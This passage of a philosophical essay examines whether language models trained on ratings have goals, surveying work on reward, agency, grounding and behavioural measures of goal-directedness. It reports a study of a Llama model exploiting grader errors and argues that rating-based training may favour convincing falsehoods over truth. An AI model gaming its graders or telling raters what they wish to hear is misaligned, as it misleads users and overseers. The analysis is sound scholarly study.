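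This resembles the chess program's value function, and it seems to conflict with Sutton's remark that language models are never surprised. But a probe can find information that a network never uses. Xu and Yuksekgonul also report causal evidence that the value neurons encode information about reward, and they used the dopamine neurons to guide a search for better solutions. In that search, though, an outside program read the neurons and chose between the model's steps. To show that the model evaluates its reasoning on its own, researchers would have to change the neurons' activity and find that the model then abandons good lines of reasoning or persists with bad ones.

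Sheshadri and colleagues found a related signal in their Llama model, an internal feature that became active when the model exploited quite different errors, such as by recommending films or adding needless decimal places. The feature was also active on the invented documents that described those errors. The shared signal is some evidence that a single aim lies behind the separate habits. But the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text in the original model, so it does not simply detect what graders like.

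In all of these cases, the model seems to track correctness or a grader's taste. Nobody has shown that chatbots contain a copy of their reward model's scores, and they would not need one to have preferences about their answers.

### Whether reward feels good

A model could rank its answers and act on the ranking without anything feeling good or bad to it. Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests pleasure, and proposes "cognition-updater" as a plainer name.

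The arithmetic of training supports him. Because training with a baseline depends only on the gap between scores, a team that scores scrubbing at −100 and blotting at −99 makes the same changes to the weights as a team that scores them at 99 and 100, given the same sampled answers. If reward were pleasure, the first model would have suffered throughout training and the second would have enjoyed it, even though both underwent the same computations. The reward minus the baseline is the same for both teams, so one could tie pleasure to that instead, but the training program calculates it after the answer is complete, and the network never receives it as input.

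Reward and pleasure are separable even in animals. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish *wanting*, the pull towards a reward, from *liking*, the pleasure of having it. Rats that had lost almost all their dopamine stopped seeking food and would have starved if not fed, but they made the same facial movements of enjoyment as other rats when they tasted sugar. Mice with unusually high dopamine pursued sweet food more eagerly but showed no stronger signs of liking it. So even if the "dopamine neurons" in language models deserve their name, they would resemble a signal linked more closely to wanting and learning than to pleasure.

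In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that companies should prepare for this. They do not claim that any current model is conscious, or that a high score is pleasant for it. They also argue that agency alone might be a reason for moral concern, so a system with its own aims might matter even if it felt nothing. Anthropic has let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations as a precaution, though it says it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status.

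A chatbot's statement that it enjoys good ratings would be weak evidence that it does. The chatbot has learned from human writing how people describe enjoyment, and raters may have rewarded it for claiming feelings or for denying them.

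## Goals as what training selected for

To find out whether a model has a goal, we may need to study how it was trained as well as how it works now. Many philosophers hold that what a thing is for depends on its history. On this view, the heart is for pumping blood because natural selection preserved it for doing so, and we find a chatbot's goals by asking what its training preserved and why.

A heart that pumps weakly is doing its job badly even if nobody examines it, so the standard doesn't depend on an observer. If training can give a model a function, as evolution gave hearts one, then the answers of a chatbot whose weights no longer change could still be better or worse by a standard of its own, regardless of what is done with users' thumbs-down clicks.

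### From hearts to learned behaviour

Something can last because of its effects without having a function. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in counting natural selection and learning from feedback among the processes that do create functions. Both can build complex features bit by bit and make a system good at bringing about some outcome in varied conditions.

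Fred Dretske had already given learning this role in his account of action, which he defined as behaviour governed by thought. Take a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its pecking counts as action because:

1. some state of its visual system tends to occur when a red pellet is in view;
2. the bird learns to peck when it is in that state;
3. it learns this partly because the state goes with red pellets.

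If the state had occurred when gravel was there instead, pecking would have brought no food and the bird would not have learned to do it. Dretske therefore thought the state amounts to a belief that a red pellet is there. His account requires learning, so it excludes thermostats, whose designers connect the temperature sensor to the heating. It also excludes the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, because that response evolved. Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter so much, when evolution and design can produce the same arrangement.

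Butlin accepts Dretske's point about learning but thinks the three conditions are too permissive. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet assigns a probability to each category, and the training procedure then uses the correct label to adjust its weights. Some pattern of activity in the network comes to occur with pictures of pandas, and training connects this pattern to the output "panda" because it occurs with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but Butlin says it merely performs a function, as a heart does, and does not pursue a goal.

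### Butlin's argument about reinforcement learning

Butlin's own account adds a condition about what the learning responds to. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Agents pursue goals, and a system has a goal only if it has the right kind of history of learning or selection.
2. Learning to respond differently to different inputs is not enough, because AlexNet does that and has no goal.
3. In supervised learning, each input comes with its correct output, and the system's outputs do not affect later inputs.
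4. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward and a new input, and the new input depends partly on what it just did.
5. A reinforcement learner can therefore come to produce an output because of what that output makes possible later.
6. When a system's outputs have this history, they exist because they add to its reward over a whole episode, and this is what it takes to have a goal.

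So reinforcement learning produces agents with goals, and supervised learning does not.

Butlin illustrates premise 5 with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the score. Suppose a game lets the player take either a coin worth 1 point or a key that is worth nothing but opens a room containing treasure worth 10. DQN estimates the total future reward for each action and corrects its estimates by temporal-difference learning, as the chess program did. Suppose also that it counts the best estimate in the next situation at 0.9 of its value, every estimate starts at zero, and each correction adds half the error. The first time the program takes the treasure, the error is 10 and its estimate for that action rises to 5. The next time it takes the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the key's estimate rises to 2.25. That is already more than the coin's 1 point, so the program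 now prefers the key because it leads to the treasure. AlexNet could not learn anything like this, since its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

Premise 2 depends on the intuition that AlexNet has no goal. Someone who thinks AlexNet has the goal of labelling pictures correctly will see no need for the extra condition. Premise 6 gives Butlin better support. Only a whole system interacts with its surroundings over an episode, by producing a sequence of outputs. Explaining that sequence by what it achieves therefore attributes a goal to the whole system, whereas a heart's function belongs to one part of the body.

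On Butlin's account, a system can be an agent without representing the consequences of its actions. In Monte Carlo control, a program plays many complete games, averages the reward that followed each move in each position, and then favours the moves with higher averages. It never predicts the next position, but later positions affect its averages, and Butlin counts it as an agent. He generally excludes programs that solve bandit problems, such as choosing between two slot machines, because one pull does not change the situation for the next.

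In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin also distinguishes minimal agency from a form that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". Systems capable of the second form use a model of their environment to search ahead. A program that takes the key only because the key has a high estimated value is a minimal agent, while one that works out that the key opens a room containing treasure is a candidate for acting for reasons.

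Because Butlin's criterion depends on a system's history, two systems that behave identically can differ in whether they have goals. Engineers could use supervised learning to train a network to copy every move DQN makes. Butlin denies that the copy would be an agent, because the key's usefulness shaped DQN's learning but affected the copy only through where its training data came from. He therefore has to accept that two procedures can produce the same network and only one of them give it a goal. He also accepts that a perfect replica of a living person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt that goals depend on history at all.

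Because Butlin's account relies on a system's history, it also implies that a system remains an agent after engineers stop its learning. Butlin sees some attraction in the alternative, that only systems still able to learn are agents. He rejects it because we are interested in agents for their actions, and an output counts as an action because of how it came about. His account therefore supports Sutton's contrast between predicting and acting, but not the idea that a model that no longer learns must lack a goal.

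### What the criterion implies for chatbots

Butlin agrees with Sutton about base models, and for a similar reason. A base model learns from fixed text, so it never learns to choose one token for the sake of later ones. Butlin allows that a chatbot could meet his condition in another way. It would have to predict how a user would respond to each possible reply, evaluate the conversations that might result, and choose its reply accordingly.

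Butlin mentions that OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT by reinforcement learning, but he does not say whether such models meet his criterion. The answer has to be inferred, and RLHF is a hard case.

If one treats the whole answer as a single action, nothing the model does affects a later input, so RLHF is close to a bandit problem in which the prompt changes each round. Described this way, RLHF does not give the model a goal.

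One can also treat each token as an action. Suppose a model answering the question about red wine begins with either "Blot" or "First", equally often. After "Blot" it always gives a short answer that scores 1. After "First" it gives careful instructions that score 3 half the time, and a muddled answer that scores 0 the other half. The average score is 1 after "Blot" and 1.5 after "First", so with a baseline of 1.25 the average update favours "First". If the model later learns to avoid the muddled answer, the average after "First" rises towards 3. Training strengthens "First" only because of the answers it leads to, much as Monte Carlo control strengthens a move because of the results that follow. On this description, RLHF does give the model a minimal goal.

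The policy-gradient update is the same whether the answer counts as one action or as two hundred, so the mathematics can't settle which description is right. Butlin's remarks on translation programs give some support to treating the whole answer as one action. Some of these programs compare several possible sentences before choosing one. He denies that this is agency, because the output is the whole sentence and the program does not choose it for its effect on later inputs.

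On the other hand, the token description matches how the system runs more closely, because a chatbot's network produces one token at a time and takes the lengthened text as its next input. But the interaction is very limited, since only the model adds to the text. A defender could reply that a mathematician writing a proof also changes only the page, and Sutton accepted that finding a proof can be a goal.

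Training over several turns comes closer to Butlin's clear cases, but only if the reward for later turns also reaches earlier ones. Suppose general advice about the carpet scores 1. Asking whether the carpet is wool scores 0 by itself, but the user's reply allows the model to give advice that scores 3. If the reward covers the whole conversation, training makes the model more likely to ask the question, because of the better advice it makes possible. If developers score each turn separately and pass no credit back, training makes the model less likely to ask.

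The most convincing candidates are models that learn to use tools. When a coding model runs a program, any error message depends on the code it wrote and affects what it can usefully do next. Models like Cursor's Composer, which reads files and runs commands, seem to meet the criterion if their training rewards earlier steps for later results.

| Training | Do the model's outputs affect its later inputs during training? | Implication of Butlin's criterion | Basis |
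|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | No goal | Butlin's own verdict |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No goal from this stage | Inference from his general claim |
| DPO on stored pairs | No | No goal from this stage | Inference from the copy of DQN |
| RLHF, with the answer as the action | No | No goal from this stage | Inference from bandit problems |
| RLHF, with each token as an action | Yes, through its own text | A minimal goal | Inference from Monte Carlo control |
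| Several turns, with reward for the whole conversation | Yes, through the user's replies | A goal | Inference |
| Tool use, with reward for the final result | Yes, through files, programs or websites | A goal | Inference |

Butlin's account links every goal a model has to greater reward. This does not contradict Turner, who denies that a trained system must be trying to get reward, because Butlin is not describing what a system has in mind. But the account is not very informative about a chatbot. A high score may depend on whether an answer is true, kind or merely impressive, and the account does not identify which of these the model's answers are supposed to be.

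### Training for truth

A model's answers can have the function of being true only if they are about something. A person who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up one string of characters after another without learning what any of them refers to. Stevan Harnad used this example to pose the symbol grounding problem for early AI. A language model trained only on text seems to be in the same position, except that it works with vectors (lists of numbers). Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether those vectors can be about anything beyond text.

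They think two conditions have to hold. A state inside the model must carry information about something in the world, and the model must have a suitable history of learning or selection. Text can satisfy the first condition because people who live in the world wrote it. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it because others have told them about it.

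Fine-tuning can satisfy the second condition. Raters often have instructions to favour truthful answers, and whether an answer is truthful depends on how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that RLHF gives a model the "ultimate function" of producing factually correct statements, which it carries out by predicting tokens. If so, a model that gives a false answer fails to perform its own function. A model can have this function without being accurate. Prey animals often react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm does little harm, but the function of the reaction is still to detect predators.

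The paper appeared in its final form in 2026. In a post about it on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the model's internal states persist through fine-tuning because they carry information that helps the model give true answers. They also argue, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board, because tracking it improves the predictions.

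If this is right, it answers Sutton's complaint that a language model's prior has no truth to approximate. But it does not show that the model has a goal. On Butlin's view, even AlexNet, an image classifier, has functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a language model's states and outputs are about the world, which they say is not enough for understanding or agency.

The philosopher Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the two stages of training. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would correctly predict what people write but name the wrong capital. Training on prediction alone would not penalise this mistake. According to Williams, RLHF tends to select against unsuitable answers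 because they are unsuitable, so naming the capital correctly can become part of the model's task.

Williams also suggests how to test whether a model relies on facts about the world or only on patterns in text. For example, Australia's capital is Canberra, but writers may well mention Australia together with Sydney more often. Researchers could adjust a model's internal activity to match either the real capitals or the patterns in text, and see which adjustment improves its performance more. They should measure performance by whether the answers are true for a model trained with RLHF, and by how probable the answers are for a base model.

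An experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2023 came close to this. When they pushed a model's internal estimate of a city's location away from the correct one, the model became worse at naming the city's country. But Williams points out that the researchers used models trained only on prediction, judged them by the true answers, and did not test whether patterns in text could explain the result instead.

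Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that prediction does not need a connection to the world, since a model could learn to predict text in an invented language whose words refer to nothing. But he finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether a model's words have meaning. GPT-3, before any fine-tuning, improved on earlier fine-tuned models across a range of language tasks, so fine-tuning is not why language models became impressive.

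Coelho Mollo and Millière note in their post that fine-tuning now contributes more to what models can do, which weakens part of this objection. The size of a training stage is also a doubtful guide to its importance for functions, which depend on why something persisted, not on how much computing it took. But Grindrod's point is still relevant to a difficulty in their argument. Much of what a chatbot encodes about capitals formed during the first stage of training because it helped with prediction. The KL penalty then discourages change during RLHF, whether or not the existing states help the model give true answers. A state that survived only because of this penalty has not acquired a new function. Coelho Mollo and Millière would have to show that fine-tuning strengthened the state, or would have weakened it if it had led to false answers.

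Grindrod thinks chatbots' words can have meaning because they belong to a language that people already use. That would be enough to make "Canberra is the capital of Australia" true when a chatbot writes it, but it would not give the chatbot the function of writing true sentences. A printing press also produces meaningful words without having that function.

### True, or only convincing

One objection to Coelho Mollo, Millière and Williams alike is that raters can reward only what seems true to them. They will rate a convincing false answer above a true one that looks false. Experts have accepted wrong answers from a model more often after it was trained with RLHF. Training may therefore select for seeming true, and if so, a falsehood that convinces everyone fully meets the standard it was trained on.

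Suppose raters know the answers to 95 questions out of 100 and share a misconception about the other 5. A model that always gives the true answer wins approval 95 times, while one that always gives the answer raters believe wins it 100 times. If the model in training can tell which 5 questions raters get wrong, training favors giving the answers they believe, and so selects against the truth on those questions.

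Philosophers have argued about a similar puzzle for decades. A frog flicks its tongue at small dark things that fly past. Usually they are flies, but the frog will also snap at a speck of dirt. Snapping at dirt is a mistake if the frog's detector is for flies, but not if it is for small dark things.

Williams adopts Shea's solution. Frogs kept the habit of snapping at small dark things because these were usually flies or other food. The size and color of these things did nothing to help a frog survive, so the function of snapping concerns food, and snapping at dirt is an error. Williams uses the example to show that a system's history can determine its task quite precisely.

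The frog example makes the objection stronger when applied to ratings, though. A frog gets no food from a speck of dirt that looks exactly like a fly, but a model gets the full reward for a false answer that looks exactly like a true one. The rater's approval played the role in the model's training that food played in the frog's evolution, and truth mattered only where it helped to produce approval. By Shea's reasoning, the selected function would be to give answers that raters find convincing.

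One reply is to trace the explanation further back. Raters approve of "Canberra" because they believe Canberra is the capital, and they believe it because it is. The answer's truth is therefore part of why training strengthened it, even though that truth had its effect through the raters' beliefs. The frog's case also involves a chain of causes, in which flies feed the frog, food keeps it alive, and staying alive lets it have offspring. Nobody takes the fact that selection ultimately depends on offspring to show that the tongue cannot be for catching flies.

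This reply works only where the facts control what raters believe. That includes questions about capitals, and probably most of the 95 questions. For the other 5, the facts do not explain the raters' approval. The most defensible conclusion is that the function varies with the subject. A model could have the function of stating the truth about geography and the function of sounding right about difficult programming problems, with no sharp boundary between the two. But if one general disposition produces both kinds of answer, it is less clear that the model's functions can be divided this way.

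A model might also get the goal of truthfulness from its developers' intentions. A badly made thermometer is still for measuring temperature because its maker meant it to be, and developers who tell raters to reward truthful answers mean their model to be truthful. But the function then comes from the model's makers rather than its learning. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment under the Brains Blog post, asks how such a model differs from a PID controller, the kind of device that keeps an oven at a set temperature, since people tune both and judge both successful. If makers' intentions are enough, the difference is small, and Sutton's defenders could say that the standard of truth belongs to the developers.

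Developers can also change what the training selects for. If they find and penalise convincing falsehoods, an answer that only seems true no longer earns the reward, and the training history begins to favour truth itself. Automatic checks can have the same effect to the extent that they are accurate. A model that uses tools can also receive feedback that no rater controls while it works on a task. For example, a program that looks correct to everyone may still crash when the model runs it, just as a frog that catches a speck of dirt gets no food.

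Finally, one could accept that the selected function is to seem true. This function would still concern the world, since raters and their beliefs are part of it, but it isn't the one the developers wanted. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly suggest that a model's contents may be partly or fully "alien", following whatever mattered for reward instead of human concepts. The model would still have a standard by which some answers are better than others. But advice to pour hot water on a wine stain would meet that standard if it persuaded someone and she thanked the model for it.

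## Goals as what explains behaviour

On a rival view, a system has a goal if and only if assuming so helps an observer predict or understand what it does, especially when circumstances change. A thermostat has a goal on this view, because anyone who assumes that it is trying to keep a room at 20 °C can predict when the heating will come on. It has no goal on accounts that define goals by training, because it has never learned anything. On the rival view, Sutton's claim that language models have no goal would be a claim about their behaviour, and researchers could test it without first settling what the ratings selected for.

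### The intentional stance

The view comes from Daniel Dennett, who called the method behind it the intentional stance. It means interpreting what something does by treating it as a rational agent. People often do this with machines. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the examples of a phone that "thinks we're in the car park" and a mail server that won't talk to the network. Shanahan regards such remarks as harmless shorthand because people don't take them literally and would not, for example, tell a mail server to try harder.

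Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, takes goals more literally. He holds that a system has a goal when attributing the goal is useful for predicting, understanding or controlling its behaviour, and he requires no deeper mental state. The system should aim for some state in many kinds of situation and keep aiming for it when disturbed. A chess program qualifies because the best way to predict it is sometimes to assume that it wants the opponent's queen. Tables and pocket calculators don't qualify. A calculator doesn't seek out any state, and assuming that it wants to get its sums right yields no new predictions.

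The thermostat is a borderline case. If someone holds a candle under it in a cold room, it turns the heating off. An observer could predict this by assuming that its goal is to keep its own sensor at 20 °C, rather than to warm the room. But the simple rule "on below 20, off above" predicts the same thing, so the goal adds almost nothing. Assuming a goal is more useful with a chess program, because the alternative is to trace an enormous number of calculations.

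This seems to make goals depend on how clever the observer is. Someone who could trace every calculation would not need to assume that the chess program has a goal, and it would be odd if the program lost its goal whenever such a person observed it. Dung avoids this problem by saying that the goal consists in an objective pattern in the behaviour. The intentional stance is a way to notice this pattern, which exists whether or not anyone needs the stance.

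Sutton adopted Dennett's idea in a 2016 note that started from McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which Matuschak quotes as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Sutton left out "in the world" when he repeated the definition to Patel, in a passage reprinted in moontower's *what is intelligence?*. His demand that a goal concern changing the world may come from those three words, but they are part of a definition of intelligence and don't restrict what counts as a goal. On McCarthy's definition, a system could have the goal of finding a proof, though its success might not count towards its intelligence. Dennett's account doesn't require a goal to concern changing the world either, since assuming that a program is looking for a proof can predict its next step very well.

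### Scoring a supposed goal

In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues proposed a numerical measure of goal-directedness. It builds on Dennett's work and depends on how well a supposed goal predicts a system's behaviour, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

A simple score of this kind compares the probability that the supposed goal gave to each choice with the probability that a blind guess gave to it:

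gain = average of log₂(probability given the goal / probability from a blind guess).

The chess program from earlier learned to chase queens by playing weak opponents. A stronger opponent now offers its queen as bait in ten positions. To keep the arithmetic simple, the program has only two moves to choose from in each position, and it takes the queen in nine of them.

| Supposed goal | Probability of taking the queen | Average gain per choice |
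|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 bits |
| Capture queens | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Win the game | 10% | −2.00 bits |

Against the weak opponents, the two goals predicted the same captures and would have scored the same, so only the bait distinguishes them. Similarly, watching a chatbot answer familiar questions reveals little about its goals, because being truthful, pleasing the user and copying what people usually write often lead to the same answer.

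Such a score has a loophole, because any behaviour fits the "goal" of behaving in exactly that way. A supposed goal therefore has to be simple enough that it could have turned out wrong. According to Arghal and colleagues, behaviour can in principle identify a system's goal if the system always acts in the best way to achieve it and researchers can redesign the surroundings as they like, but language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. A system that misunderstands its surroundings can also appear to have a different goal.

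### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model can also fail because it lacks the ability, with nothing wrong with its aim. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MacDermott's, often equate goal-directedness with doing well. They propose

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

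A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. Two models whose towers both average 16 cm can score differently. If the first measures blocks well enough to average 17 cm, it scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. If the second measures too badly to average more than 16 cm, it scores 1 because it did as well as it could.

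The models measured blocks with a deliberately unreliable tool. One reading of a 10 cm block has a typical error of 1 cm, and averaging four readings halves the error. The researchers told the models that repeated measurements would help. They had each model estimate heights, compare arrangements and build towers as separate tasks, then simulated how it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

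Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and every one of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

In another task, the models had to build two towers of roughly equal height while a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted them. No model did this perfectly, but the same two still scored very high because they built as well in the full task as when they only had to build. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when it only had to build, but it did no better than the others on the full task.

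The models kept roughly the same order across all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something about the model and not just the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The second result is hard to interpret, because a model that tries less after being told this may be following instructions.

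The goal in all these tests came from the prompt, so the tests don't directly show whether ratings give a model goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have fine-tuned the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. If so, a low score could reflect either a second goal acquired in fine-tuning or a habit of brevity, and the experiment can't tell these apart.

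### Looking inside as well

Arghal and colleagues approached the problem of ability differently, by asking whether a model's mistakes make sense given what it "believes". They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way through square grids, drawn in text, to a goal specified in the prompt. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares a side and from open floors to mazes. The model made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was heading for the goal rather than following a memorised pattern.

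The exceptions involved keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short paths, the model collected it 67% of the time.

An observer would therefore predict the model's behaviour better by assuming that it wants to reach the goal and is also drawn to keys. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If they are right, the aim of reaching the goal came from the prompt and the attraction to keys came from training, more likely from text about games than from human ratings of answers.

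The team then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurred, but on average they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

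That conclusion needs some caution, because a move chosen at random also has a fair chance of being right on a slightly wrong map. Across all moves, about 87% of the model's choices fitted the real grid, against 82.5% for the reconstruction, and altering the model's activity in a single layer did not change its behaviour. So there is decent evidence that the model has a rough internal map, but less evidence that it uses the map the probes recovered to choose its moves.

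The activity also contained signs of a plan. Before the model started reasoning, a probe predicted all of its first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, against about 0.1% for random guesses. After the reasoning, the probe was better at predicting the next move and worse at predicting the fifth. Someone who doubts that behaviour alone is enough for having a goal will find this more persuasive than any success rate, but the goal again came from the prompt.

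### Goal drift

A goal that a model drops under mild pressure predicts little about its behaviour. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how firmly four models kept to a goal set in the system prompt. Each model managed a simulated investment fund and was told either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news stories and emails from colleagues arguing for the opposite, but no order to switch.

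The drift score compares investment with and without this pressure. A model that puts 80% of its budget into suitable companies without pressure and 60% under pressure has drifted by 0.2. When the goal was stated plainly, models told to cut emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37, and models told to make money drifted by 0.51 to 0.93. Only the two most capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, almost completely abandoned profit. The results don't show whether these models preferred low emissions or the emails on that side were more persuasive. Telling a model that this was its "one and only goal", and to ignore the other completely, greatly reduced the drift.

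In a harder test, the model's instructions were to pursue profit for a while in order to cut emissions later. GPT-4o mini often failed to switch back to cutting emissions after 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched its new investments back in all 240 runs, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens.

The researchers also looked for the cause of the drift. Padding the conversation to the same length with one repeated token had little effect, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier messages with nonsense, drift rose as the nonsense accumulated, which they take as tentative evidence that models copy the pattern of their own past actions. If so, some apparent adherence to a goal is copying too, because a model that has bought low-emission shares for twenty rounds can keep to its goal just by buying them again.

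While designing the study, the researchers noticed that pressure on the models to drop the goal in their prompt worked better when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. An email explaining how higher profits would help pension funds influenced the models more than a blunt demand did. The researchers think fine-tuning was still affecting the models even though they had an explicit goal. They give no measurements, but this is what we would expect if fine-tuning had given the models a goal. If we assumed that a model wants to help whoever is writing to it, we could predict when it would drop the goal in its prompt.

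All four models date from 2024. The researchers advise against using this simulation to compare later models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Fitting aims to a model's choices

Researchers can record a model's choices and work out which mixture of aims would best explain them, instead of giving the model a goal and watching what happens. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this method at several points during preference fine-tuning, so it bears on ratings more directly than the other studies.

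They borrowed a theory of politeness. A friend has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it was. The speaker can choose among eight replies, which include "terrible" and "not amazing". According to the theory, she weighs three aims, which are to inform her friend, to make her friend feel good, and to come across as someone who strikes a certain balance between honesty and kindness. The probability of each reply is proportional to

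exp(α × (w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression)),

where the w's are the weights on the aims and α measures how consistently she picks the best option.

We can leave out the third aim and assume that "terrible" is 1 unit more informative than "not amazing" but 1 unit less kind. With α = 3, a speaker who gives information a weight of 0.8 and kindness a weight of 0.2 will choose "terrible" 86% of the time. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, that falls to 35%. Fitting the model means working backwards from the speaker's choices to the weights.

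Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of preferences, the crowdworkers' choices in HH-RLHF and a synthetic set called UltraFeedback, which stresses truthfulness and following instructions. They trained each model on each set with both DPO and PPO, for eight combinations. UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information, and HH-RLHF to a higher weight on kindness. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. But the starting model mattered more than the preferences or the method. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama throughout training, and the two did not converge when trained on the same preferences.

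This is evidence that preferences can shift what a model's choices seem to aim at, in the direction one would expect from what the judges favoured. The evidence is clearer for DPO than for PPO, because a single reward model, trained on parts of both datasets, scored all the answers in the PPO runs. This gave the two sets of preferences less chance to produce different behaviour. Both models had also already been through instruction training, so the study shows what further preference training does to fine-tuned models, but not what the first round does to a base model.

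A critic can also object that the theory's aims are assumed rather than discovered. It describes every speaker as weighing the same three aims, so fitting it will produce some weights for anything that answers the questions. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other aims may describe language models better. On held-back data from a set of commercial models, the average squared error was 0.03 for the fitted weights and 0.06 for randomly chosen ones, so the fitted weights have some predictive value. But on the view that goals are whatever predicts best, the theory must also predict better than an explanation without aims, such as a table of how often people describe bad cakes as "not amazing".

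When a prompt told the commercial models to be informative or to be kind, the weight they gave each goal shifted much more than it did for people under the same instructions. This raises another doubt, because goals that one sentence can change seem shallow compared with a person's honesty, although readiness to adopt whatever aim the prompt supplies is itself a stable and predictable trait that developers train for.

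### The words raters would approve of

Shanahan describes a chatbot trained on human ratings without attributing any goals to it. He says that when people ask a base model who first walked on the Moon, they are really asking which words are likely to follow that question in human writing. He thinks fine-tuning changes this only a little. His example is Boris Frump, an invented politician whom half the public adores and the other half despises. A base model asked to complete "Boris Frump is a" might produce lavish praise or a crude insult. A model whose raters favoured neutrality might write "well-known politician". According to Shanahan, people who prompt the rated model are asking which words are likely to come next, out of those that users and raters would most approve of.

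This closely matches the formula for the optimum in RLHF, which shifts the starting probabilities towards responses that raters approve of. The shift can be large, although Shanahan calls it slight. In the carpet example, it raised the probability of blotting from 40% to 83%.

On Dennett's view, however, Shanahan has described a goal while trying to avoid one, because raters' preferences predict what the chatbot will say about a new politician better than phrase counts from old newspapers do. Shanahan could answer that customers' preferences also predict a restaurant's menu, and a menu has no goals. The comparison is partly fair, but a menu lists only the dishes that somebody put on it, while a chatbot composes answers to questions that no rater ever saw. The comparison becomes weaker the more reliably raters' approval predicts those new answers.

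Shanahan's stronger argument is that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in the light of evidence from the world. This matters because explaining an action by a goal normally also requires a belief about how to reach that goal. A simple question-answering program can't do this kind of revision. He accepts that the intentional stance becomes "more compelling" for a system that consults outside sources and corrects itself, but insists that such a system is still very unlike a person. He was writing in 2022 and early 2023. Coding agents now run a program, read the error and change the program, which meets part of his condition, though what they learn this way usually stays in the conversation and does not change the weights.

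### Goals that belong to a character

Others would say that any goals belong to a character the model plays and not to the model. Shanahan describes how developers can turn a base model into an assistant by placing a short hidden script before the user's question. In the script, a person talks to a clever and knowledgeable AI, and the model supplies the AI's next line. On this view, the AI in the script may want to help, just as Macbeth wants the crown, but it doesn't follow that the model producing the lines wants anything.

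A base model will continue a swindler's letter or a nurse's notes, depending on which it is given. A character's goals may predict the next page of one text, but no single character's goals predict what the model writes across different texts. If human ratings make one helpful character appear in nearly every conversation, they give the system as a whole a stable aim that the base model lacked, at least for the purpose of prediction.

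The comparison with an actor is also imperfect. We know the actor doesn't want the crown because we can watch how he behaves after the play, but a chatbot has no life outside its role in which to show other wishes. The character it plays can also have real effects. An assistant playing a thief can steal real money if it has access to somebody's bank account.

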